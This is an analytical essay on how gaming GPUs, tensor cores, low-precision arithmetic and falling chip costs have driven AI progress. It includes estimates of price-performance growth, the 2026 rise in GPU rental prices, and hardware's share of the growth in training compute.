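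Nvidia removed this obstacle in two steps. In 2006 it replaced the separate vertex and pixel units with identical cores that could do either job (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). This helped games because the separate units had often sat idle, for example when a scene had many pixels but few triangles. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language similar to the widely used C, which let programmers use the cores without mentioning graphics. A year later it added hardware for 64-bit numbers, which scientists often need and games hardly use. So by then Nvidia was deliberately selling its chips for more than games, though neural networks were not yet an important market.

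### The first results on gaming cards

Raina and his colleagues at Stanford University used a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores. They trained *deep belief networks*, which learn patterns from unlabeled images. Moving data between the computer's main memory and the card could easily take longer than the arithmetic, so they kept all the weights on the card and sent over training images in large batches.

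The card trained single layers 12 to 72 times faster than a CPU, with the largest gains for the largest layers. In their biggest test, with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. They estimated that training a four-layer network with 100 million weights would take about a day instead of several weeks. The recent networks they listed for comparison had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights.

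The gains were smaller for other methods, so even in 2009 the choice of chip gave some methods a much bigger advantage than others. A network that looked at overlapping patches of an image ran only about 10 times faster, because it multiplied many small matrices instead of a few large ones. For sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks, Raina and colleagues had to design a new algorithm, and it still ran only 5 to 15 times faster.

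Cireşan and his colleagues in Lugano used the same model of card to test whether a plain, old-fashioned network would do well if it was large enough. The test used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained the network with backpropagation, a decades-old method that traces errors back through the layers to correct each weight, and slightly distorted the images on each pass so that it rarely trained on the same one twice. The card made the main calculations 40 times faster. Their best network had 12 million weights, took 114.5 hours to train and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. At a fortieth of the speed, training would have taken about six months.

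The best earlier result was 39 errors. A difference of four errors could easily be chance, but the plain network still matched methods that were considerably more complicated. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress may matter more than progress in algorithms and software. Their experiment supports this for one small task on which earlier methods already made few errors.

AlexNet convinced most of the field in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the network in a competition to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The three researchers had trained it on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which sold for $500 each at release. The network had about 60 million weights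 and was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so they put half of it on each.

We can estimate AlexNet's training compute from a few published figures. The network went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Each time, an image took about 1.4 billion FLOP to classify and roughly twice that to correct the weights, for a total of about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Together the two cards could do at most 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP over the five to six days of training, so they averaged about 30 percent of their full speed.

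In the same year, Google had made a similar effort without GPUs. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) ran a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* used GPUs for the same task ("COTS" stands for commercial off-the-shelf parts). In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) says it used four GPUs and two CPU cores, but these figures probably describe one machine in a small cluster.

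### How AI chips grew apart from gaming chips

Nvidia has made GPUs for data centers since 2006, but the big differences from gaming cards came in 2016, when it added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic. This is faster than 32-bit arithmetic, takes up less of the chip and halves the memory used per number. That year Nvidia also began to give data-center GPUs *high-bandwidth memory*, which has a very wide connection to the chip and can deliver weights much faster than the cheaper memory still used in gaming cards.

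In 2017 Nvidia added *tensor cores*, units that multiply whole matrices, to its GPUs. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. In the same time, one of the first tensor cores could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, so one tensor core did 64 of these pairs per tick. In *How AI Can Keep Accelerating After Moore's Law* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), Microsoft engineer Doug Burger said that GPUs had kept improving because engineers could tailor them to the particular mathematics of graphics or machine learning.

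Later tensor cores work with larger matrices and with numbers stored in fewer bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace the formats down to 4 bits, which Nvidia's chips have supported since 2024. Four bits have only 16 possible combinations. The usual 4-bit format uses them to represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Each small block of numbers shares a scale factor that multiplies them all.

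The two matrices from before show why this suits AI better than geometry. The largest number in each is 0.8, so a simple choice is to scale them so that 6 stands for 0.8. Rounding to the nearest available value then gives these results:

| | Exact numbers | After rounding to 4 bits | Exact result | Rounded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a corner | 0.8, −0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.53, 0.53, 0.8 | 5 and 10 | 5.3 and 9.3 |
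| Layer of neurons | 0.3, −0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.27, −0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0 and 8 | 0 and 9 |

The turned corner lands in the wrong place, so a player might see the object shrink or bend as it turns. The layer's error is larger, but it may not change the network's answer. A neuron in a real network adds up thousands of products whose rounding errors partly cancel, and training can compensate for some of the remaining error. Developers still have to check that a network works at low precision, and they usually keep some calculations at higher precision.

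Hardware designed for AI has also changed games. Since 2018, Nvidia has put tensor cores in its gaming cards, where they run the neural network that DLSS uses to enlarge a game's picture.

### Was it an accident?

Games contributed to the growth of AI because sales to gamers helped pay for chips that AI researchers could not have funded themselves. Hooker writes that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to produce. A development cost of $80 million comes to $80 per card if a company sells a million gaming cards, but $80,000 per machine if it sells a thousand machines to laboratories. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but Hooker writes that these soon disappeared because there was no consumer market to support them.

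The same history also weakens the argument from Pong. Researchers had most of the components of deep networks by 1989, and CPUs became vastly faster over the next twenty years, yet few researchers took the approach seriously until about 2012. Hooker blames this delay largely on CPUs, which were too slow at multiplying large matrices. Another possible explanation is the lack of large labeled collections such as ImageNet, but MNIST was more than ten years old when Cireşan's team used it, and backpropagation was older still, so in that case the obstacle was probably speed. The argument's third premise, that AI systems can use additional compute, therefore depends on the kind of compute as well as the amount.

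Hooker calls this a *hardware lottery*, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main recent example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to better handle rotated objects and how parts form a whole. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips, because they use operations that can't easily be expressed as large matrix multiplications. This put capsule networks at a disadvantage, but they might have lost anyway. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

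Luck may also have played a smaller part than the word "lottery" suggests. As Hooker herself recounts, researchers argued in the 1980s that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware, partly because the brain works that way. They knew roughly what kind of machine they wanted long before they could afford one. They were lucky that gamers wanted a similar machine and bought it in large numbers.

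The switch from CPUs to GPUs was also a one-time gain. If hardware speed doubles every two years, a 40-fold speed-up equals more than ten years of progress, and researchers got it as soon as they rewrote their programs. The gains from lower precision are limited too. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before a single bit is left. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such gains could continue. A forecaster who extends a trend that includes these gains has to explain what will replace them.

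### AI now shapes the chips

The obvious reply to Hooker is that AI no longer gets its chips by luck. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can direct hardware design as well as follow it. It recommends writing algorithms for future chips before they are widely available, which would also create a market for those chips. Tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory and 4-bit formats all fit this reply. It also fits that Nvidia now gives 64-bit arithmetic a lower priority in its data-center chips, although many scientists still depend on it.

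But Hooker notes that a new chip pays off only if its use lasts more than three years, so chipmakers optimize for older models with proven customers. Even then, a method may have to change to fit the chip. *Pruning* makes a network smaller by setting unimportant weights to zero, ideally wherever they are. Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to exploit these zeros since 2020, but only if at least two weights in every group of four are zero.

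*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialized chips could lock the field into transformers, the network design behind most current language models, and hold back alternatives such as text diffusion. Text diffusion typically starts from a scrambled passage and refines all of it in several rounds. Lock-in matters for forecasting AI progress because chips built for current methods make those methods more likely to keep getting cheaper to run, but also make it more expensive to switch to others if they stop improving.

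Games used to be Nvidia's largest market. Nvidia (2026) reported record gaming revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, but data centers brought in twelve times as much. The company then stopped reporting gaming separately and now includes it in "Edge Computing", along with workstations, cars and robots. Our World in Data (2026) matched the old categories to the new ones to keep a continuous series. The latest figures in the table come from Nvidia and from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

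| Period | Total revenue | Data centers | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $193.7 billion (90%) | $16.0 billion (7%) |
| February to April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $75.2 billion (92%) | part of $6.4 billion |
| August to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion (93%) | part of $8.2 billion |

In the last year that Nvidia reported gaming revenue separately, gaming made up about 72 percent of its revenue from outside data centers. If that share has held, games now account for about 5 percent of Nvidia's sales, even though its best gaming card was selling for over $4,000 when PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs* covered the change in reporting.

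Gaming revenue could no longer cover Nvidia's research and development, which came to $18.5 billion in the year to January 2026. When games paid for most of the development, GPUs kept improving whether or not neural networks worked. The money now comes mainly from companies that expect AI to be worth the investment, so a few disappointing years for AI could also slow the hardware progress that AI forecasts rely on.

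## How fast does the computing power a dollar buys grow?

At a fixed numerical precision, the computing speed a dollar buys has grown by roughly 30 to 40 percent a year since the mid-2000s, doubling every two to two and a half years. Published estimates for recent GPUs range from 26 to 49 percent because researchers have studied different chips, counted different operations and used different prices. None of these estimates extends past 2025. In 2026 GPUs became more expensive to buy and to rent, so by autumn a dollar of rent bought less computing than a year earlier.

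### Before GPUs

The economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of calculation back to the nineteenth century, when people did it by hand. In 2001 he estimated that, for electronic computers, the speed a dollar buys had doubled every 1.6 years. Epoch AI lists this result with other early estimates in its 2022 study of GPUs. Nordhaus measured speed in instructions per second, and the choice of measure matters. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a doubling time of 1.7 years for instructions per second and 2.3 years for FLOP/s. Over twenty years, the speed a dollar buys would grow 3,500-fold measured in instructions per second and about 400-fold measured in FLOP/s.

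Writing for AI Impacts, Grace (2017) found signs that computing was getting cheaper more slowly than before. Over the previous couple of decades, it had become ten times cheaper about every four years. In the latest data, this took about twelve years, which means the doubling time for computing power per dollar rose from 1.2 years to 3.6. Grace used GPU speed ratings from Wikipedia and test results from the benchmarking company Passmark. She called the slowdown tentative because prices and speeds often conflicted between sources.

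Errors of this kind matter much more over short periods. Suppose a price is wrong by a factor of 3. If computing becomes 10¹⁵ times cheaper over 60 years, the error changes the estimated rate by about 3 percent. But at the slower rate Grace found, computing becomes only about 2.2 times cheaper in four years, so the same error could hide all the progress.

Later work supports a milder slowdown. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines put the doubling time between 2008 and 2018 at three to four years. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years in a larger dataset. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes 8.2 years, about halfway between Grace's two figures.

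### Estimates for GPUs

Epoch AI's 2022 dataset contains 470 GPU models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. It starts in 2006 because most earlier data sheets don't list speed in FLOP/s. Pong came out more than fifty years ago, so the measured record for GPUs covers only about the last twenty years of that period.

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs and found launch prices for 68 of them. In a 2026 study, Epoch AI instead calculated the average price-performance of the AI chips that companies actually bought in each quarter. The table gives the results, with 95 percent intervals for Epoch AI's 2022 figures and 90 percent intervals for its 2026 figures. The last column extends each rate for ten years to show how much the differences matter.

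| Study | Chips and period | Speed per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time in years | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s | 33% | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 17-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 of these GPUs, used in machine learning | 32-bit FLOP/s | 40% | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 28-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 of these GPUs, each the best value of its month | 32-bit FLOP/s | 26% | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 10-fold |
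| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit FLOP/s, no inflation adjustment | 31% | 2.5 | 15-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the same 68 GPUs | 16-bit FLOP/s, no inflation adjustment | 41% | 2.0 | 31-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per second | 49% (36–66%) | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | 54-fold |

For 32-bit arithmetic, the two broad samples give similar growth rates of 33 and 31 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues also quote 30 percent from a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI. The economist Martin Baily and his colleagues reported that the price of a given speed fell about 24 percent a year. Taken literally, this means a dollar bought 32 percent more speed each year, because 1 ÷ 0.76 is about 1.32. But they also reported that speeds rose 23 percent a year and prices fell 1 percent, which would mean a dollar bought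 only 24 percent more.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) allows a separate rough check. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year and training costs about 3.5-fold, so compute per dollar has grown by about 43 percent a year. This is close to the 16-bit result, and modern AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

### Why the estimates differ

Number precision accounts for much of the spread. A 2019 analysis by Asya Bergal, which Epoch AI summarizes, found that computing power per dollar doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit operations, every 3.0 years for 16-bit operations, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition. Epoch AI suspects that Bergal's nine data points were too few, since she used only the best chip at each time. In Epoch AI's own data, the doubling time for 16-bit arithmetic was 2.3 years, not significantly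 different from that for 32-bit arithmetic.

Del Sozzo and colleagues get a higher 16-bit growth rate partly because they put a GPU's ordinary cores and its tensor cores into one series. They argue that the two compete for space on the chip, so a designer can trade one for the other. The combined series includes the one-time jump of about tenfold that came with 16-bit hardware and tensor cores. Spread evenly over 18 years, a tenfold jump equals growth of nearly 14 percent a year.

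Speed per dollar grew more slowly than chip speed because chip prices rose. In the same dataset, 16-bit speed grew 62 percent a year while launch prices rose 15 percent, so speed per dollar grew 41 percent a year (1.62 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.41). Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. It raises Epoch AI's figure from 45 to 49 percent, so it would probably add a few percentage points to the figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

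The prices are uncertain because Nvidia usually announces no official price for its best data-center chips, and large customers negotiate their own. For its 2026 study, Epoch AI used reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders to estimate what buyers paid. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it used what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the profit included in the price an outside buyer would pay. Google's TPU v6e looks about 2.5 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's best chip in the study, partly because the comparison uses Google's cost but Nvidia's selling price.

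When chips are weighted by sales, price-performance improves in bursts. On Epoch AI's scale, the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, scores 1.00 at its 2025 price. It scored 0.80 in early 2023, when it cost $30,000 instead of $26,000 and dollars were worth more. The GB200 and GB300, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, score 1.76 and 2.33. In the third quarter of 2024, the H100 and the closely related H200 accounted for 71 percent of spending on the chips in the study. By the end of 2025, the two Blackwell chips accounted for 79 percent.

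The average therefore grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025 it rose 2.5-fold, or 40 percent a year. Epoch AI's fitted trend is steeper, at 49 percent a year, because the rise came in a burst between two flatter stretches. The period contains only one full change of chip generation, and the trend's interval of 36 to 66 percent cannot account for the possibility that the next one will bring a smaller gain or take longer.

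In the 2022 study, GPUs used in machine learning improved faster than GPUs in general. Epoch AI suspected this was because laboratories had moved from middling chips to the best ones as their budgets grew, a gain they could not repeat once they were buying the best chips. Epoch AI therefore considered a doubling time of two years too optimistic and settled on about 2.5 years.

### Huang's law

*Huang's law* is a much faster trend named after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. It originally held that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which is a doubling every 1.1 years. In the version it presented in 2024, Nvidia claimed a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or 138 percent a year. That figure compares the 16-bit speed of the P100 from 2016 with the 4-bit speed of the B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024.

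The final figure also assumes that the B200 doubles its speed by skipping the zeros in a pruned network. We can undo these changes one at a time. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so each return to a higher precision halves it:

| Chip and type of arithmetic | Trillion operations per second | Multiple of the P100 |
|---|---|---|
| B200, 4-bit, skipping zeros | 20,000 | 1,053 |
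| B200, 4-bit | 10,000 | 526 |
| B200, 8-bit | 5,000 | 263 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,500 | 132 |
| P100, 16-bit | 19 | 1 |

Skipping zeros and using fewer bits account for a factor of eight. The remaining 132-fold gain still works out to 84 percent a year, compared with 62 percent in the wider set of Nvidia chips. The P100 is an especially favorable starting point because it came out a year before Nvidia introduced tensor cores. The B200 also joins two large pieces of silicon into one GPU.

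Using 4-bit numbers does improve performance when a network tolerates the rounding, but chipmakers have few bits left to remove. Huang's law also leaves out the price of a chip, so it doesn't measure price-performance.

### Comparing a P100 with a GB300

To illustrate long-run progress, Epoch AI compares the P100 with the GB300, which came out nine years later, in 2025. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and performs about 200 times as much computation. Epoch AI reports about 37 times the performance per dollar, though dividing these rounded figures gives 36. That is growth of 49 percent a year, since 1.49⁹ is about 36. This rate matches the trend for 2023 to 2025 partly by chance, because it comes from only two chips, while the trend averages the sales of many.

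Epoch AI's measure is meant to make computing speeds at different precisions comparable. It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000 trillion bit-operations a second, and so does one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Halving the bits therefore doesn't raise the score unless it more than doubles the speed.

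The newest chips don't follow this rule. The B300, the same generation of GPU without Nvidia's own CPU attached, does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second but 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations, more than three times as many. It has 184 times the P100's bit-operations at 4 bits, close to Epoch AI's 200, but only 118 times at 8 bits, so the figure of 200 appears to depend on the 4-bit speed.

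Using speeds and memory figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the comparison can be repeated with the same price ratio of 5.5:

| What is compared | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-operations, as Epoch AI counts them | about 200-fold | about 37-fold | 49% |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 118-fold | 22-fold | 41% |
| Memory bandwidth | 10.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 7.5% |

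The 16-bit row is consistent with the 41 percent from the wider dataset. The last row shows a much slower kind of progress, which FLOP/s per dollar does not measure.

### Memory improves more slowly

*Memory bandwidth* is the amount of data a chip can move to or from its memory each second. Across Nvidia's data-center GPUs, bandwidth doubled every 3.4 years and memory size every 3.3 years, while the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.4 years. As a result, newer chips have to do more arithmetic with each piece of data they fetch to run at full speed. In 2007 Nvidia's C870 could do about 4.5 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte (eight bits). The P100 could do about 26, and the B300 can do about 292.

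When a language model writes for one user, the chip's memory speed limits how fast it can write. A typical model has to read all its weights from memory for each new piece of text. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, so it does one operation per byte. The B300 can read 7.7 trillion bytes a second, so it does at most 7.7 trillion operations a second, or 0.3 percent of the 2,250 trillion it could otherwise do. The model would write no faster on a chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory.

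The chip can avoid most of this waste by serving many users together. If it fetches a weight once and uses it for 292 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. In practice, each user's own data also takes up memory and bandwidth. Training benefits too, because it processes many examples at once. Storing weights in 4 bits also helps, since the chip can then fetch four times as many weights per second as with 16 bits.

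Memory improved even more slowly per dollar. Bandwidth grew only 7.8 percent a year, doubling in about nine years, and memory size grew 9 percent, doubling in about eight. Like the 41 percent for 16-bit speed, these figures use launch prices not adjusted for inflation. At these rates, in ten years a dollar would buy 31 times as much 16-bit arithmetic but only about twice as much bandwidth. How fast price-performance grows therefore depends on the task, and an AI system slowed by memory gains much less from new chips than their FLOP/s suggest.

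All these speeds are also theoretical maximums. Nvidia calculates them at a clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot, and software and the connections between chips slow real systems further. The growth rate is unaffected if real systems fall short by the same proportion every year, but the widening gap between arithmetic and memory makes that doubtful for some uses.

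### Prices rose in 2026

Renting an H100 GPU became more expensive between October 2025 and March 2026, which normally doesn't happen with aging chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which uses a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, the rent on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, from a low of $1.70 an hour to $2.35. A dollar therefore bought 28 percent less computing on the same chip.

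SemiAnalysis found providers with no H100s left to rent and customers renewing contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Most observers had expected the rent of older chips to fall when Blackwell chips arrived, because Blackwell chips can do a calculation much more cheaply. Even an unchanged rent means that these customers gained nothing from progress in hardware, during a period in which growth of 40 percent a year would have doubled or nearly tripled what a dollar buys.

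SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, and from tools that generate images and video. Supply also suffered as hardware prices rose. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some companies then delayed or abandoned new data centers. SemiAnalysis sells price data and sometimes arranges rentals, so it has an interest in the market, but other sources also found increases.

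*Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article in Russian, reports that an index from Silicon Data rose for both the H100 and the B200 between January and August. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports new list prices at Nebius, which rents out AI chips. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives figures for the B300 from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity.

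| Chip | Type of price and source | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100 | Silicon Data index, *Какая амортизация GPU?* | just under $2 (January 2026) | close to $3 (August 2026) | about +50% |
| H100 | Nebius list price, Asianet Newsable | $3.85 | $4.50 (from October 1, 2026) | +17% |
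| B200 | Silicon Data index, *Какая амортизация GPU?* | just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50 to $5.80 (August 2026) | about +15% |
| B200 | Nebius list price, Asianet Newsable | $7.15 | $8.50 (from October 1, 2026) | +19% |
| B300 | Liquid Compute index, The Business Times | $4.55 (November 2025) | $7.19 (late November 2026) | +58% |

The changes are more informative than the levels, because the sources measure different kinds of rental. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 customers paid an average of $2.74 for an H100 hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Someone who compared the price paid in one year with the price advertised in the next could find a 29 percent rise that never happened.

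The largest reported increases need more caution. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, estimated that rents had risen since January by 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The B200 figure fits the Silicon Data index only if rents nearly doubled after August. Andreessen Horowitz took its data from Ornn, a startup in which its crypto fund had led an early investment, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*.

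Gaming cards became more expensive too. The Next Web's *GPU prices are approaching 2.5x their launch cost* (2026) reports that the card makers Asus and Gigabyte raised prices for the second time that year, after blaming the first rise on a shortage of memory chips. One version of the RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, was selling for $4,982, almost 2.5 times the launch price of Nvidia's own model. If the price-performance of graphics cards grows 30 percent a year, a 2.5-fold price rise cancels about three and a half years of progress. Gamers also had to compete with Chinese companies, which bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 because they couldn't get enough data-center chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

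### Shortage or slower progress?

A shortage raises the price of existing chips, while slower technical progress means that new chips improve less on old ones. Nebius's price list offers a rough way to distinguish the two. The B300 does about 3.54 times as many bit-operations per second as the H200. It cost 1.74 times as much to rent before October 1, 2026 ($7.85 compared with $4.50) and 1.76 times as much afterwards ($9.50 compared with $5.40). Rents for both chips rose by about a fifth, but a dollar still bought about twice as much computing on the B300 as on the H200.

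Trade rules can also change prices without any change in technology. American export controls bar the sale of B300 racks in China. According to Tom's Hardware, a rack that sold for about $600,000 internationally reportedly sold there for $2.8 million, 4.7 times as much. But the rent of a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, attributed the fall to new American restrictions, which left Asian data centers with capacity they had expected to rent to Chinese firms.

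Every new GPU needs memory, so expensive memory raises both the cost of making the chip and the price a seller can ask, which makes the two harder to separate. The effect should pass if memory makers add enough capacity. But if AI companies keep ordering memory faster than factories can make it, new chips could offer less computing power per dollar for years, even while their circuits improve as fast as before. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the memory shortage to widen the gap between arithmetic and memory.

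Nobody has yet measured how much 2026 changed the trend in purchase prices. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed 49 percent a year in November, but the sales data behind that figure end in 2025. Futures contracts, in which traders agree today on a rent for a later date, would show whether traders expect the shortage to last. Two exchanges plan to offer them but were still waiting for regulators' approval. Newcomer reports that two investors had stayed away from compute-trading startups partly because the shortage might be temporary.

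A forecast of AI progress depends much more on the growth rate than on a one-time price rise. If computing power per dollar grows 40 percent a year and prices permanently jump by 38 percent, buyers reach each later level of computing power per dollar about a year late. If growth instead slows from 40 to 20 percent a year, after ten years a dollar buys only about a fifth of the computing power it would have bought at the original rate.

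## How much of AI progress is due to better hardware?

Better hardware supplied about a quarter of the recent growth in training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model. The rest came mainly from larger budgets. If we also count better methods as a source of AI progress, hardware's share falls to between 12 and 15 percent. Before 2012, better hardware may have accounted for nearly all the growth in training compute.

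### Splitting the recent growth

Researchers combine hardware, money and methods in a single measure called *effective compute*. It multiplies training compute by the gain from *algorithmic progress*, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, effective compute doubles, although the chips do no more operations than before. So for any year:

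growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × gain from algorithmic progress

According to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, spending grows 3.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. We can work out each factor's share by counting doublings, because doublings add up. Growth of 5.2-fold is 2.38 doublings, of which 0.58, or 24 percent, come from price-performance and 1.81 from spending.

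Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a factor of 3 a year and cites a 2025 estimate of about 6, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. The table combines Epoch AI's figures with an algorithmic factor of 3 and then 6. Its last row uses the factors from *From AGI to ASI*, which are 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms.

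| Inputs | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from price-performance | Share from spending | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | not counted | 5.2-fold | 24% | 76% | – |
| Epoch AI | 3-fold | 16-fold | 15% | 46% | 40% |
| Epoch AI | 6-fold | 31-fold | 12% | 36% | 52% |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 3-fold | 11-fold | 17% | 38% | 45% |

These shares are rough because the inputs cover different periods. The training compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip price trend in 2023, while the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress uses models from 2012 to 2023. The shares also change from year to year. If training compute grew fivefold every year, hardware accounted for about 4 percent of that growth when price-performance was rising 6 percent a year, and 43 percent in the year when it doubled.

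### From ENIAC to rented H100s

Hardware looks far more important over a longer period. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a 2026 post by the research group MIT FutureTech, estimates what a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost in different years. The group estimates that training a current leading model takes roughly that much computation.

The earliest machine is ENIAC, an electronic computer built for the United States Army in 1946. It did about 500 FLOP/s, so it could have done 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP by running nonstop for nine years. It cost $487,000 to build, and nine years of electricity would have cost about $237,000. Each operation therefore cost about five millionths of a dollar, and 10²⁶ of them would have cost 5 × 10²⁰ dollars. Adjusting for inflation multiplies this by about 17. The post makes similar calculations for Titan, the world's largest supercomputer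 in 2012, and for rented H100s.

| Hardware | Speed assumed | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 dollars | Fall since the previous row | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 FLOP/s | 8.6 × 10²¹ | – | – |
| Titan, 2012 | 25% of 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $12 billion | 719 billion-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Rented H100s, 2026 | 40% of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip | $105 million | 114-fold | 1.40-fold |

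The post gives the fall from ENIAC to Titan as "719 trillion-fold", which is a thousand times too large. Because of this error, MIT FutureTech concludes that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment between 1946 and 2012. The corrected ratio is about 1.7.

MIT FutureTech also contrasts the enormous gains before 2012 with "minimal efficiency gains" since. Most of that contrast comes from comparing a 66-year period with a 14-year one. The cost fell 1.51-fold per year in the earlier period and 1.40-fold per year in the later one, so the halving time only lengthened from 1.7 years to 2.0. The rate at which developers increased their spending changed much more.

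According to the post, investment grew 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and has grown 4.3-fold a year since. These rates look like the growth of training compute, which already includes the gains from hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 4.1-fold a year in the compute of notable models. In an addendum to its 2018 analysis, OpenAI found that the compute behind well-known results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, or grew 1.4-fold a year, although it considers the older figures accurate only to within a factor of ten. If the post's rates describe compute, better hardware accounts for essentially all of the growth before 2012 and 23 percent of it since.

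As another check, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 217 million times as large as AlexNet's 2012 training run, which took 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If hardware became 114 times cheaper per FLOP, spending per run must have grown about 1.9 million-fold. Hardware then accounts for 25 percent of the doublings in training compute.

The factor of 114 is uncertain. The post assumes a rent of $1.50 an hour for an H100, which is less than customers paid in 2026. At October's average of $2.74, the run would cost $192 million and the cost would have fallen only 62-fold since Titan, but hardware's share would still be 22 percent. Titan's speed is also rated for 64-bit arithmetic and the H100's for 16-bit, so some of the gain came from using fewer bits. AlexNet's gaming cards had about 11 times Titan's rated speed per dollar of purchase price, which suggests that the cost of AI training fell less after 2012 than the comparison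 with Titan implies.

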